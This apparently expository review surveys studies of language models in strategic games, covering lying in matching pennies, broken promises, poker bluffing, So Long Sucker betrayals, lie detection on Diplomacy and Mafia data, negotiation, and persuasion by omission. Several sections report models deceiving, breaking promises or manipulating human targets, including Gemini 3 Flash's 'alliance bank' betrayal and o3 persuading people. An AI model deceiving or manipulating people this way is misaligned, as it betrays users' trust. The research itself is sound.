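The advice game gave models little reason to mislead the receiver. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) gave 18 models released between 2023 and 2025 more reason to mislead. In their main game, matching pennies, two players each pick A or B. One wins if the picks match, and the other wins if they differ. The model picked first, in secret, and then wrote the other player a message in its own words. The prompt didn't ask it to deceive anyone. Taylor and Bergen counted how often the message named an option the model hadn't picked, over 144 trials per model in each version of the game.

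The highest rate in matching pennies was about 50 percent. A higher rate wouldn't be more deceptive, because an opponent who knows that a player always lies can simply assume the reverse. Messages that are false half the time tell the opponent nothing. However, a model that named A or B at random would also reach 50 percent, so this rate alone isn't evidence of strategy. Better evidence comes from changing the game:

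| Change from the main game | Models that misstated their choice significantly less often |
|---|---|
| All payoffs are zero | 11 of 18 |
| The other player picks before the message arrives | 11 of 18 |
| The prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |
| Both players can get their best result together | 4 of 18 |

Many models lied more when a lie could help them, but this effect remained statistically significant in only four models after Taylor and Bergen corrected for the number of comparisons.

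Models with better scores on reasoning tests tended to adjust more to these changes. In each of two pairs of closely related models, the one with reasoning training lied much more in matching pennies. This suggests that training models to reason makes them better at recognizing when a lie would benefit them, but reasoning models usually receive more training overall, which could also explain the difference.

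Small changes in wording also had large effects. GPT-4 Turbo never lied after the reminder that lying is wrong, while Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often. Llama lied less when the researchers stated more explicitly what the other player knew. As in the beauty contest, the results therefore apply only to the models and prompts tested.

### Broken promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models from 2024 and 2025 would keep a public promise. In one of their six games, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally. With three players, each token a player contributes returns only half a token to her, so she earns most by contributing nothing. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly promised, instructed it to maximize its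 payout, and asked for its actual choice.

On average, the models broke 56.6 percent of these promises. The rates ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 57 percent and GPT-5 at 64 percent.

These numbers aren't necessarily evidence of deception, because the promises were assigned and every possible promise was tested. A player who ignores her promise will break it half the time in the three games with two options, and five times out of six in the three games with six options. If all six games count equally, she will break 67 percent of her promises without trying to deceive anyone. GPT-5 mini broke 66.7 percent with three, four and five players, which matches the rate for ignoring promises. Six of the nine models broke clearly fewer, so they either gave the promises some weight or tended to repeat the option named in the prompt.

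Shi and colleagues argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably also break one it made itself. This is plausible but untested, and a model could reasonably treat a promise it did not choose as irrelevant.

The study also separates broken promises that hurt the group from those that don't. For example, if two players promise to volunteer for a task that needs only one volunteer, one of them can back out and gain without anyone losing. When models could gain by breaking a promise without harming the group, they did so 73 percent of the time. When at least one way to gain would harm the group, they took a harmful option 38 percent of the time. This resembles Gneezy's finding that people lie less when the receiver loses more. But harmless and harmful opportunities mostly came up in different games, so the gap may be due to the games rather than to concern for others.

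In most cases where a model broke a promise, its written reasoning didn't acknowledge this. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that models optimize their payoffs without reflecting on the promise. But the prompt called for only brief reasoning, so a model may have considered the promise without mentioning it.

### Dishonest declarations in a sustainability game

Promises matter more when players meet again. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of GPT-5 mini played a game of up to 40 rounds. Each copy built industry and weapons and could attack its neighbors to take their industry. Industry and weapons used up a shared environment, and everyone lost if it ran out. The prompt falsely suggested that the copies could restore the environment.

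Before each round, a copy could declare whom it would attack, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues counted a declaration as a lie if it didn't match what the copy did next. By this measure, 44 percent of declarations were lies when the prompt gave no permission to lie, and 65 percent when it did.

In most of these lies, the copy either didn't carry out a threat or attacked a different neighbor from the one it had named. Promises of peace followed by an attack made up only 0.4 to 2 percent of all declarations. If copies seldom promised peace, they could have broken a higher share of those promises.

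The count also includes changes of plan, since a copy might sincerely intend to attack a neighbor and then find that the neighbor has built more weapons. The 44 percent is therefore the share of declarations that turned out to be wrong, and some unknown part of it was deception. Permission to lie doubled the share of attacks on a different target, from 17 to 34 percent, which suggests that some of the additional mismatches were deliberate. But telling a model that it may lie could also suggest that it should.

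When the copies were given a record of how truthful their neighbors had been, they lied about as often overall but attacked less often after a promise of peace. These results all come from one small model, so they are weak evidence about models in general.

### Bluffing in poker

Poker players mislead each other with bets instead of statements. Suppose the pot contains $100 and one bet remains. The bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and the caller has a hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor bets $100, and the caller can fold or pay $100 for a chance to win $200.

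Let q be the probability that the bet is a bluff. Calling earns the caller, on average,

200q − 100(1 − q) = 300q − 100.

This is zero when q is 1/3. The caller should always call if more than one bet in three is a bluff, and always fold if fewer are.

To see why the bettor should bluff at this rate, suppose 20 of her 50 possible hands are unbeatable and 30 are worthless. She always bets the good hands. The table shows the average amount she collects per hand if she also bluffs with some of the worthless ones.

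| Worthless hands she bluffs with | Bets that are bluffs | Caller always folds | Caller always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | $40 | $80 |
| 10 of 30 | 33% | $60 | $60 |
| 30 of 30 | 60% | $100 | $20 |

A caller who knows the bettor's strategy will choose the response that pays the bettor less. That leaves the bettor with $40 if she never bluffs, $20 if she always does, and $60 if one bet in three is a bluff. She should bluff less often when her bets are smaller. For a bet of size b into a pot of size p, the best share of bets that are bluffs is b/(p + 2b), which is 25 percent for a bet of half the pot and about 17 percent for a bet of a quarter of the pot.

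In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) had seven models play 1,000 hands of Texas hold'em against one another. Players combine two private cards with up to five shared cards that appear in stages, and they bet after each stage. The researchers counted a bet or raise as a bluff if it came after the first shared cards appeared and the player had less than a 35 percent chance of winning. Grok 4, which had the highest bluffing score, bluffed six times, or in 5.5 percent of its bets and raises at that stage. Four of the six bluffs made everyone else fold.

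This is lower than the shares above, which apply to a final bet against one opponent. A bluff at a table of seven may have to make several players fold, so players should bluff less often there. The rate is also uncertain, because six bluffs are consistent with a true rate of roughly 2 to 12 percent. Singla and colleagues require 20 bluffs for full confidence in a score.

The bluffing score mainly rewards bluffs that succeed, look intentional and come at a promising moment, so a high score doesn't mean that a model bluffs often. One part of the score goes up when a model bluffs less.

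Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected far more data for *Game Arena*, in which ten models from 2025 played 900,000 two-player poker hands. Before any shared cards appeared, Gemini 3 Pro raised with 53 percent of its hands when first to act, GPT-5.2 with 92 percent and GPT-5 mini with 98 percent. GPT-5.2 won the most money of the ten and GPT-5 mini lost the most, so aggressive betting alone doesn't explain success.

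How often a model raises in poker doesn't measure how often it bluffs. A player who raises with nearly every hand must be raising with many weak ones, but a weak hand can still improve as more cards appear. The prompt also told the models to play close to equilibrium unless they could exploit an opponent, so their play doesn't show how much they would bluff without that instruction. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues have published the hands, so other researchers could calculate how often each model bluffed on the final bet.

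Neither study includes human players or asks a model to predict when a person will bluff. A successful bluff ends the hand before anyone has to show their cards, so for a fair comparison, researchers would need records of human play that include the cards players never showed.

With such records, researchers could give a model the shared cards and the betting, and ask how likely the last bet was to be a bluff. If one bet in three is a bluff, always answering "one third" gives an average log-likelihood of −0.64. A model would have to score higher than that to show that it can help distinguish bluffs from other bets.

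### So Long Sucker

Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed So Long Sucker in 1950. Four players place colored chips on piles and capture them until one player is left. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win, so every winning alliance ends in betrayal.

*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) is the developer's account of an online version of the game. The game used six models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. In January 2026, four of them played 146 games against one another. Gemini 3 Flash won 70 percent of the longest games, often after persuading others to leave their chips with it in an "alliance bank" that it later closed. The other three models won 20, 10 and 0 percent, so there may have been as few as ten of these longest games.

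The developer then opened the game to the public on the website for a month, with one person facing three models in each game. People won 535 of the 605 completed games, or 88.4 percent, compared with 25 percent if all four players had been equally likely to win. The developer counts the 605 games as 605 people, but some people may have played more than once.

Players who volunteer for a strategy game online are probably better at it than average. Only about one in six sessions in which somebody took a turn reached the end, so people may also have quit when they were losing. The developer disputes this because the human player had already been eliminated in only 0.7 percent of abandoned games. This is some evidence against it, but players can often tell that they are losing long before they are eliminated. Even so, 88.4 percent is so far above chance that people very likely had a large advantage.

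The developer concludes that the models' deception works on other models but not on people, because Gemini 3 Flash won 70 percent of the longest games against models and only 3.7 percent against people. But people won 88.4 percent of the games they played in, which left the three models an average of about 3.9 percent each, so Gemini did about as well as the average model in those games.

The models also hardly tried Gemini's most successful trick, the "alliance bank", on people. The phrase appeared only seven times in about 600 games with a human player. The developer's broader count of manipulative phrases is 1,245, but 1,000 of those are "as promised", which an honest player might also use.

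A better explanation, which the developer also gives, is that the models mostly attacked one another. When a model captured a pile and could eliminate a chip, it chose another model's chip 86 percent of the time. Random choice would have given 67 percent, since each model faced two other models and one person. The person could wait while the models weakened one another. The result is therefore good evidence that people played better than these models, but it only weakly suggests that they saw through the models' lies.

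The study has no games played by four people, so it doesn't show how people lie to one another in So Long Sucker. But it recorded 8,231 messages from human players. Researchers could calculate lying rates for both people and models in the same games by comparing their messages with their later moves.

### Do models lie when people would?

None of this evidence shows that models lie as often as people do. Gneezy's senders made false statements of fact for real money, while most of the model studies counted any mismatch between a message and a move. A rate of 44 or 57 percent on that measure therefore can't be compared with the 52 percent in Gneezy's high-stakes version, even though the numbers are close.

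There is better, though still limited, evidence that some models lie in similar situations. Like people, many of them lie more when they have something to gain. It is less clear whether they also lie less when a lie would do more harm. None of these studies tests whether models lie out of envy, as some people do.

Researchers could use Gneezy's design to test directly how well models predict human lying. They could vary the sender's gain and the receiver's loss separately, use new payoffs and wording so that models couldn't repeat his published results, and give people and models the same instructions. They could also ask each model what share of people would lie in each version, because a model that rarely lies itself might still predict that share well.

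## Recognising when a person is lying

Researchers can also give a model records of real conversations and ask it to judge whether a person was lying. The researchers already know the answer. The test doesn't depend on whether the model itself would lie.

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from true statements. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results for 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. On average, they judged 54 percent of statements correctly. They recognised 61 percent of the true statements but only 47 percent of the lies. This pattern fits truth bias, the tendency to believe others whether or not they are honest.

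*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tests whether these poor results arise because people rely on the wrong signs or because lies leave few signs to find. A model could do better than people in the first case, but in the second it too would have few signs to use.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are lies. Most experiments use half lies and half truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reexamines Bond and DePaulo's results with this in mind. Lies are much rarer in ordinary conversation. If 5 percent of messages are lies, a judge who always answers "true" is 95 percent accurate but catches no lies.

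### Models as lie judges

Early tests found that models believed people even more often than other people did. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock collected nearly 1,000 judgments from people and models, including GPT-4. People were right 50 to 53 percent of the time and judged 59 to 64 percent of statements to be true. The models judged 67 to 99 percent to be true.

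*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), a later series of 12 studies, found the opposite bias in some settings. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, judged recordings of people. When people described their feelings about friends, the model believed 71.7 percent of them and was right 57.7 percent of the time, its highest accuracy. When interviewers questioned people about cheating, it called more than three quarters of them liars.

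*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one study the model recognized 85.8 percent of lies but only 19.5 percent of truths. The table shows how accurate such a judge would be at two base rates, compared with Bond and DePaulo's average person. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

| Judge | Lies recognized | Truths recognized | Accuracy if half are lies | Accuracy if 5% are lies | Accusations that are right if 5% are lies |
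|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47% | 61% | 54% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash in one study | 85.8% | 19.5% | 53% | 23% | 5% |
| Always answers "true" | 0% | 100% | 50% | 95% | makes none |

Gemini detected far more lies than people do, but only because it labelled almost everyone as lying. Those labels would be about as reliable as random ones.

The tendency to accuse nearly everyone also helps explain the worst result in the series. Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9 percent when Markowitz and Levine used a realistic share of liars, so that most interviewees were honest. People are right about these interviews more than 70 percent of the time.

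The model seems to have reacted more to the setting than to the speaker, tending to judge people truthful when they talked about friends and deceptive when they were under interrogation. Higley counts over 19,000 AI judges, but all were the same model with different personas, so the large number doesn't make the result more general. The result is weak evidence about the stronger models of 2026.

### Lies in Diplomacy

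Players of the board game Diplomacy choose for themselves when to lie, whereas in most experiments researchers tell people when to lie. Seven players each control a European country and negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies and often betray them.

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues recorded 17,289 messages by 84 players in 12 games that each lasted more than a month. Senders marked their own lies, and receivers marked the messages they suspected. About 5 percent of the messages (842) were lies. Roughly a third of these were about the players' moves. In others, players feigned loyalty, gave false excuses or held back information.

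Because lies are so rare in this data, researchers often use a measure called macro F1 instead of accuracy. It starts from two numbers. Recall is the share of lies that a judge catches, and precision is the share of its accusations that are right. F1 combines them into one score, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for lies and truths. A judge that always answers "true" scores about 0.98 on truths and 0 on lies, so its macro F1 is 0.49.

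In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained seven classifiers on the Diplomacy messages. Four of them scored between 0.39 and 0.51, at best slightly better than always answering "true". The best classifier scored 0.60. It combined features of the game, such as the players' scores, with features of the wording, such as pronouns, hedging and sentiment. It also used BERT, an older network that turns text into numbers that other programs can use.

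Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, tested a general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,000 of the messages, 80 of which were lies. They gave it each message, the board position, and the moves that Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, expected the sender to make. They also trained their own classifier.

| Method | Lies caught (recall) | Accusations that were right (precision) |
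|---|---|---|
| Llama, asked whether the message was deceptive | 55% | 9.5% |
| Llama, checking promised moves against expected ones | 6.5% | 15% |
| Trained classifier using text and the value of the offer | 24% | 95% |
| Accusing 45.5% of messages at random | 45.5% | 8% |

When asked directly, Llama flagged 45.5 percent of messages as lies. Flagging that many messages at random would have caught about 36 of the 80 lies. Llama caught about 44, a difference that could be due to chance. The prompt may have contributed to this poor result, since Llama often treated any mismatch between a message and Cicero's expected moves as a sign of deception, although a player usually has many reasonable moves.

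### Offers that are too good to be true

The trained classifier did much better, partly because it used information about what each player stood to gain. For each proposal, Wongkamjan and colleagues used Cicero to rate both players' prospects and calculated three numbers.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for help and promises not to attack. If Austria keeps its promise, Italy's prospects are 7 from helping and 5 from following its own plan, so the offer appears to be worth 2 to Italy, which the researchers call the bait. If Italy helps and Austria attacks anyway, Italy's prospects drop from 7 to 2, and this loss of 5 is the switch. If Austria attacks, its own prospects are 6 with Italy's help and 3 without it, and this gain of 3 is the edge. The classifier combined these three numbers with BERT's representation of the message.

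In the test, the classifier wrongly flagged only one message as a lie, but it missed three quarters of the actual lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no specific proposal for it to evaluate. The classifier works for offers, but a player can falsely claim to be a loyal friend without proposing a move.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested their classifier on a much larger collection of Diplomacy games between people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4 percent of messages, and human reviewers who compared the promises with the actual moves judged 73 percent of the flags correct. The test is useful for checking transfer to new games, but precision was clearly lower than before, and some of the players were machines. Neither this study nor *PU-Lie* compares its classifier with the suspicions receivers recorded, although the data would allow it.

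### Training on one kind of lie and testing on another

Researchers have trained many classifiers that detect written lies better than chance, but a classifier can do this without learning anything about lying. Suppose its true examples are hotel reviews from a website and its false ones come from people paid to invent reviews. The classifier could separate the two by learning how paid writers differ from hotel guests, which wouldn't help it judge a suspect's alibi.

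A better test is to train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another. *UNIDECOR* (2023) makes this easier by putting deception datasets into a common format. They include the Diplomacy messages, online Mafia games and a television game in which celebrities lie about the contents of a box. If a classifier did well on a dataset it wasn't trained on, that would suggest it had found signs shared by different kinds of lies. But there is reason to doubt that many such signs exist. Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Deceptive Text Across Cultures*, note that the signs of deception depend strongly on the subject, the culture and the type of lie.

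Datasets also differ in how they define a lie. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) defines deception by what the writer believes, so a true statement she thinks is false counts as an attempt to deceive, but a false rumor she believes does not. The paper examines whether texts collected under this definition contain weaker signs of deception than the usual datasets. If they do, high scores on the usual datasets may not carry over to ordinary written lies, whatever the model.

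### Recorded games of Mafia and Werewolf

In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and kill somebody each night. Every day, the surviving players discuss who the killers might be and vote one player out. The mafia members have to pretend to be innocent for the whole game, so judges have much more evidence to assess than a single statement.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, the transcripts of 28 Mafia games between people and asked it to name the two mafia members. They removed any text that revealed the role of a player who had been voted out. With ten players there are 45 possible pairs, so a random guess names both members 2.2 percent of the time and at least one 37.8 percent of the time. Most of the games had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing a little easier.

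| Result on human games | GPT-4 Turbo | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mafia member named | 58.6% | 40.3% |
| Both named | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The model therefore did better than chance, and it generally improved as it saw more of the game. It named at least one member in 46 percent of games after the first day and in 74 percent of games that reached a third day. But the averages in the table count each game once for each day, so they rest on less evidence than 87 independent transcripts would provide. Kao and colleagues don't report how well people do with the same transcripts.

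GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse on 35 games played by copies of GPT-4o, naming at least one mafia member 52.3 percent of the time. This is weak evidence for Kao and colleagues' conclusion that models deceive better than people, because a six-point gap could easily be due to chance with so few games, and random guessing was also less successful in the larger GPT-4o games. The conversations were also very different, with GPT-4o's messages averaging 110 words and people's averaging six.

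Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, tested judgments of single statements instead of whole games. Twelve models judged 2,360 statements from films of people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short game of the same kind. They labelled statements as true, false or neutral, where neutral includes questions, guesses and opinions. The correct label depended on what the speaker knew at the time.

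GPT-4o correctly classified about 74 percent of all statements by novices and 70 percent of those by experienced players. But most statements were neutral, and it was right about only 28 percent of the true or false ones, mostly because it labelled too many of them neutral. Llama 3 8B scored much higher on the novices' true and false statements, with 68.5 percent correct, but only because most of them were honest. It didn't correctly identify a single lie.

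The earlier conversation was much more useful to the models than the speakers' appearance. Without the conversation, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on novices' true and false statements fell from 39 to 13 percent, while adding a picture of the speaker made almost no difference. This makes sense in a game where players catch liars by noticing contradictions. The study has no human score, so it can't show whether people would do better with the same clips.

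*Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (Bauer, 2025) compares models' and people's decisions about whom to trust, rather than their ability to detect lies. In Secret Hitler, players vote on whether to trust a proposed government that may include secret fascists. Llama 3.1 70B's votes matched those of expert human players 59.7 percent of the time, while simple rule-based programs matched them 86.7 percent of the time. A model that can't reproduce people's trust decisions would be a poor substitute for them in such games, even if it were good at finding liars.

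Newer models may be better at finding liars. In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) had 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, play Among Us, a game with a hidden impostor, against one another. Among the open models, larger ones were better at identifying the impostor but no better at deceiving. The impostors were also models, so this skill may not carry over to catching people who lie.

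### Predicting a lie before it happens

All of these studies give the model something the person has already said. Predicting that a person will lie is a different task, since the forecaster has to rely on the person's situation, incentives and past behavior. This may be easier in some cases, because a skilled liar's message can look exactly like an honest one even when her reasons to lie are obvious from the game board.

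There is very little direct evidence on whether language models can recognise when a person is lying. The closest comes from a 2015 study of the game Diplomacy by Vlad Niculae and colleagues, which Wongkamjan and colleagues cite. It found that the language two players use with each other changes before one betrays the other. But a betrayal is a move in the game rather than a false statement, and the study predates modern language models.

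The Werewolf data suggest that simple facts about a situation can help predict when a person is lying. When experienced players stated their role in the game, 52 percent of the statements were lies, compared with 19 percent for novices. A forecaster who knew only how experienced the players were could therefore predict lies better than one who gave everyone the same odds. The edge in Diplomacy, which measures how much a player would gain from deceiving another, might help in the same way if researchers calculated it before the player sent a message.

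The Diplomacy records would allow a proper test. Researchers could stop each game just before a message, show a model the board and the conversation so far, and ask how likely the next message is to be a lie. The model should beat the average log-likelihood of about −0.20 that comes from always answering 5 percent. It should also beat a forecast based on how often that sender has lied before, because otherwise it may only have learned which players are dishonest, not when they lie.

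## Negotiation, persuasion and crisis bargaining

People can bargain hard without lying to one another as Diplomacy players do. Each side knows what a deal is worth to itself but has to guess what it is worth to the others. Few studies have put people and language models in the same negotiation. In the most careful comparison, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had both play a trading game.

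### Trading chips

Three players each start with ten chips in each of two, three or four colors. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other color, each player's value is drawn at random between 10 cents and $1, and players don't see one another's values. They take turns offering chips of one color for chips of another, until everyone has made three offers. The other two players decide at the same time whether to accept each offer. If both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. Players earn the increase in the value of their chips from trading.

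If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the seller and 90 cents to the buyer, each blue chip sold creates 70 cents of value. The number of green chips paid for it only determines how the buyer and seller split that value.

| Trade | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 blue for 3 green | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| 5 blue for 5 green | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 5 blue for 8 green | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |

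The seller would like the last trade best, but it is risky. If blue chips were worth only 70 cents to the buyer, the buyer would refuse because the trade would lose them 50 cents.

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 Americans, who played 144 games. The researchers then had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play games with the same starting chips and values. They also wrote a program, called a Bayesian agent, that starts by treating all possible values as equally likely and rules some out after each reply. If another player refuses two green chips for three blue ones, for example, the program rules out values below 33 cents for that player's blue chips. It then makes the offer with the highest expected gain.

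The researchers compared each group's total gain with the largest gain possible if someone who knew all the values redistributed the chips without leaving anyone worse off. The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent of this maximum, depending on the number of chip colors. People and GPT-4o achieved 54 to 69 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent. With three colors, GPT-4o achieved 62 percent and people achieved 59 percent.

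Although people and GPT-4o gained about the same, they made different offers. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o tended to offer more than it asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and many of its offers would have earned it little or even cost it money. Other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

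The example above shows how such different offers can produce similar totals. A generous offer moves value from one player to another without destroying it, and in a group of generous players everyone also receives generous offers. But each group in the study contained only one kind of player, so GPT-4o never faced players who would take advantage of it. It might do much worse against people, or against the Bayesian agents. A researcher who looked only at total gains would also have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o simulated human bargainers well.

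GPT-4o often traded too early as well. Qian and colleagues give the example of a player who swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered a ten-for-ten swap worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left.

People may have made one-for-one offers to be fair, as the researchers believe, or because such offers are the easiest to work out. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Many players described their strategy as fair or cooperative, but they couldn't see one another's values, so they couldn't know whether an equal number of chips meant an equal gain.

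Prompts that had a model generate several offers and then pick one barely improved the results. Two newer reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, couldn't reliably propose valid trades, so the findings apply only to two models from 2024.

### Bargaining against a theoretical standard

Researchers can also compare models with a theoretical standard instead of with people. *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the ultimatum game, which allows a single offer, and open-ended Nash bargaining. John Nash proposed that two rational bargainers will agree on the deal that maximizes the product of their gains. In the chip example, that deal is five or six green chips for the five blue ones, which gives a product of 3.0, compared with 1.5 for three or eight green chips. Comparing a model with this standard can show whether it bargains hard, but not whether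 it bargains as people do.

In one simulation where models with assigned personalities haggled as buyer and seller, competitive and cunning negotiators did better than altruistic and cooperative ones. Both sides were models, so the result doesn't show that these traits help people negotiate, or help models negotiate with people.

### The MindGames task

Persuasion also depends on what the other person knows and wants. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested whether people and models can find this out and use it. Planning theory of mind is the ability to work out how to change somebody's beliefs so that they act differently, whereas the false-belief task only requires a prediction.

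In the game MindGames, a persuader talks to a target who has to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario, each proposal affects the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, three for each proposal, and can reveal or withhold any of them but can't make false claims. The target knows only five.

Suppose the target wants more of all three things. It adds a point to a proposal's score for each increase it knows about and subtracts one for each decrease. The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A.

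| What the target knows | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because it keeps its first choice in a tie |
| Also that C makes language models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B increases both speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader has to reveal two of the four missing facts and hide the other two. Praising A isn't enough, and revealing all four facts leads the target to choose B. Since B is the best proposal for the target, a successful persuader misleads it by omission.

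The target in this study was a program that always chose the proposal with the most points, regardless of rhetoric. It answered questions honestly but never volunteered information. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in the "revealed" version but had to ask about them in the "hidden" version.

Revealing facts at random rarely works. If a persuader picks n times from the nine facts and may repeat some, the probability of revealing both useful facts and neither harmful one is

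(7ⁿ − 2 × 6ⁿ + 5ⁿ) / 9ⁿ.

There are 9ⁿ possible sequences of n picks, and 7ⁿ of them avoid the two harmful facts. Of these, 6ⁿ miss the first useful fact and 6ⁿ miss the second, so we subtract both groups. The 5ⁿ sequences that miss both useful facts are in both groups, so we add them back once. The probability of picking both useful facts and neither harmful one is highest with six picks, at 7.5 percent.

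Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. In the hidden version, people succeeded 29 percent of the time, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, which did not do significantly better than chance. In the revealed version, people succeeded 22 percent of the time and o1-preview 78 percent.

Showing people what the target knew and wanted didn't help them, which suggests that their main difficulty was choosing the right facts. The models chose facts well but didn't find out enough first. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40 percent of games, while none of the models tested did so in more than 23 percent. People's results also varied widely, with some never persuading the target in up to five attempts and others succeeding every time.

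### Persuading real people

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested o3, a stronger reasoning model from 2025, in a follow-up titled *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. They first had it play against the same program and compared its results with the earlier human results. They then replaced the program with human targets, who acted on assigned wishes in one experiment and on their own wishes, estimated from a survey, in another.

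| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, revealed | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned wishes | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own wishes | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Like o1-preview, o3 failed the hidden version against the program. But it persuaded human targets at least as often as human persuaders did. Its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed versions, and the 94 percent figure comes from only 18 games.

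The researchers also excluded more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned or estimated wishes, so the remaining targets may have been more careful than most people. In the last experiment, o3's lead in the revealed version remained significant when the researchers relaxed this exclusion rule.

### Why persuasion doesn't require a model of the other mind

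The number of facts revealed helps explain why o3 failed against the program. In the hidden version, o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game on average. Five or six random picks would succeed about 7 percent of the time, so o3's 6 percent success rate is about what random choice would achieve. People asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts on average. Two or three random picks would succeed only 2 to 5 percent of the time, but people succeeded 29 percent of the time, so they must often have chosen the right facts deliberately.

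When the targets were people with assigned wishes, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per hidden game and still persuaded half of them. Moore and colleagues calculated that, after the same conversations, the program would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2 percent of the hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. So almost none of these successes came from revealing the right pair of facts.

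Human targets differed from the program in three ways. When two proposals seemed equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people could do the persuader a favor without giving anything up. People also volunteered information about what they wanted, as a target does by asking which option is best for the environment. And people could change their minds about what mattered. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which could make a target care less about them.

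o3 could have done all this without working out what a particular target believed, just as a salesperson can sell a lot by giving every customer the same good speech. In the experiment with assigned wishes, the targets' choices were as good for them as the program's would have been in 81 percent of games and better in the other 19 percent, so the targets weren't simply making mistakes.

Human persuaders mostly succeeded in the same way, so persuading a person isn't good evidence of planning theory of mind in people either. Unlike the models, though, people also showed this ability against the program, where no other approach worked.

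Moore and colleagues conclude that people understand beliefs and wishes as causes of behavior, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and successful arguments. But they acknowledge that o3 might instead have had trouble planning over several messages, keeping track of what it had learned, or talking to such an uncooperative partner. The experiments show that o3 can persuade without planning theory of mind, but they don't show that it lacks this ability entirely.

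### A wargame with national-security experts

In a crisis between states, leaders bargain with threats as well as offers. Researchers study these crises with wargames, in which players make decisions for the two sides of an invented conflict. Wargames are especially important for nuclear strategy, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.

The main comparison between people and models, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), is now a few years old. In it, 214 national-security experts played through a simulated crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. They formed 48 teams, each advising the American president. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then chose how to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by writing out a whole team's discussion and decisions,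 with 80 simulated teams per setting.

The teams could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts' rates, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The rates for these actions may still have differed, because the samples were only 48 human and 80 simulated teams. If about half the teams chose an action, the gap would have to be roughly 18 percentage points to be statistically significant.

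The models were not consistently more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, they were more likely to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. There was no clear pattern in the second move. Longer simulated discussions led to more aggressive decisions, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts.

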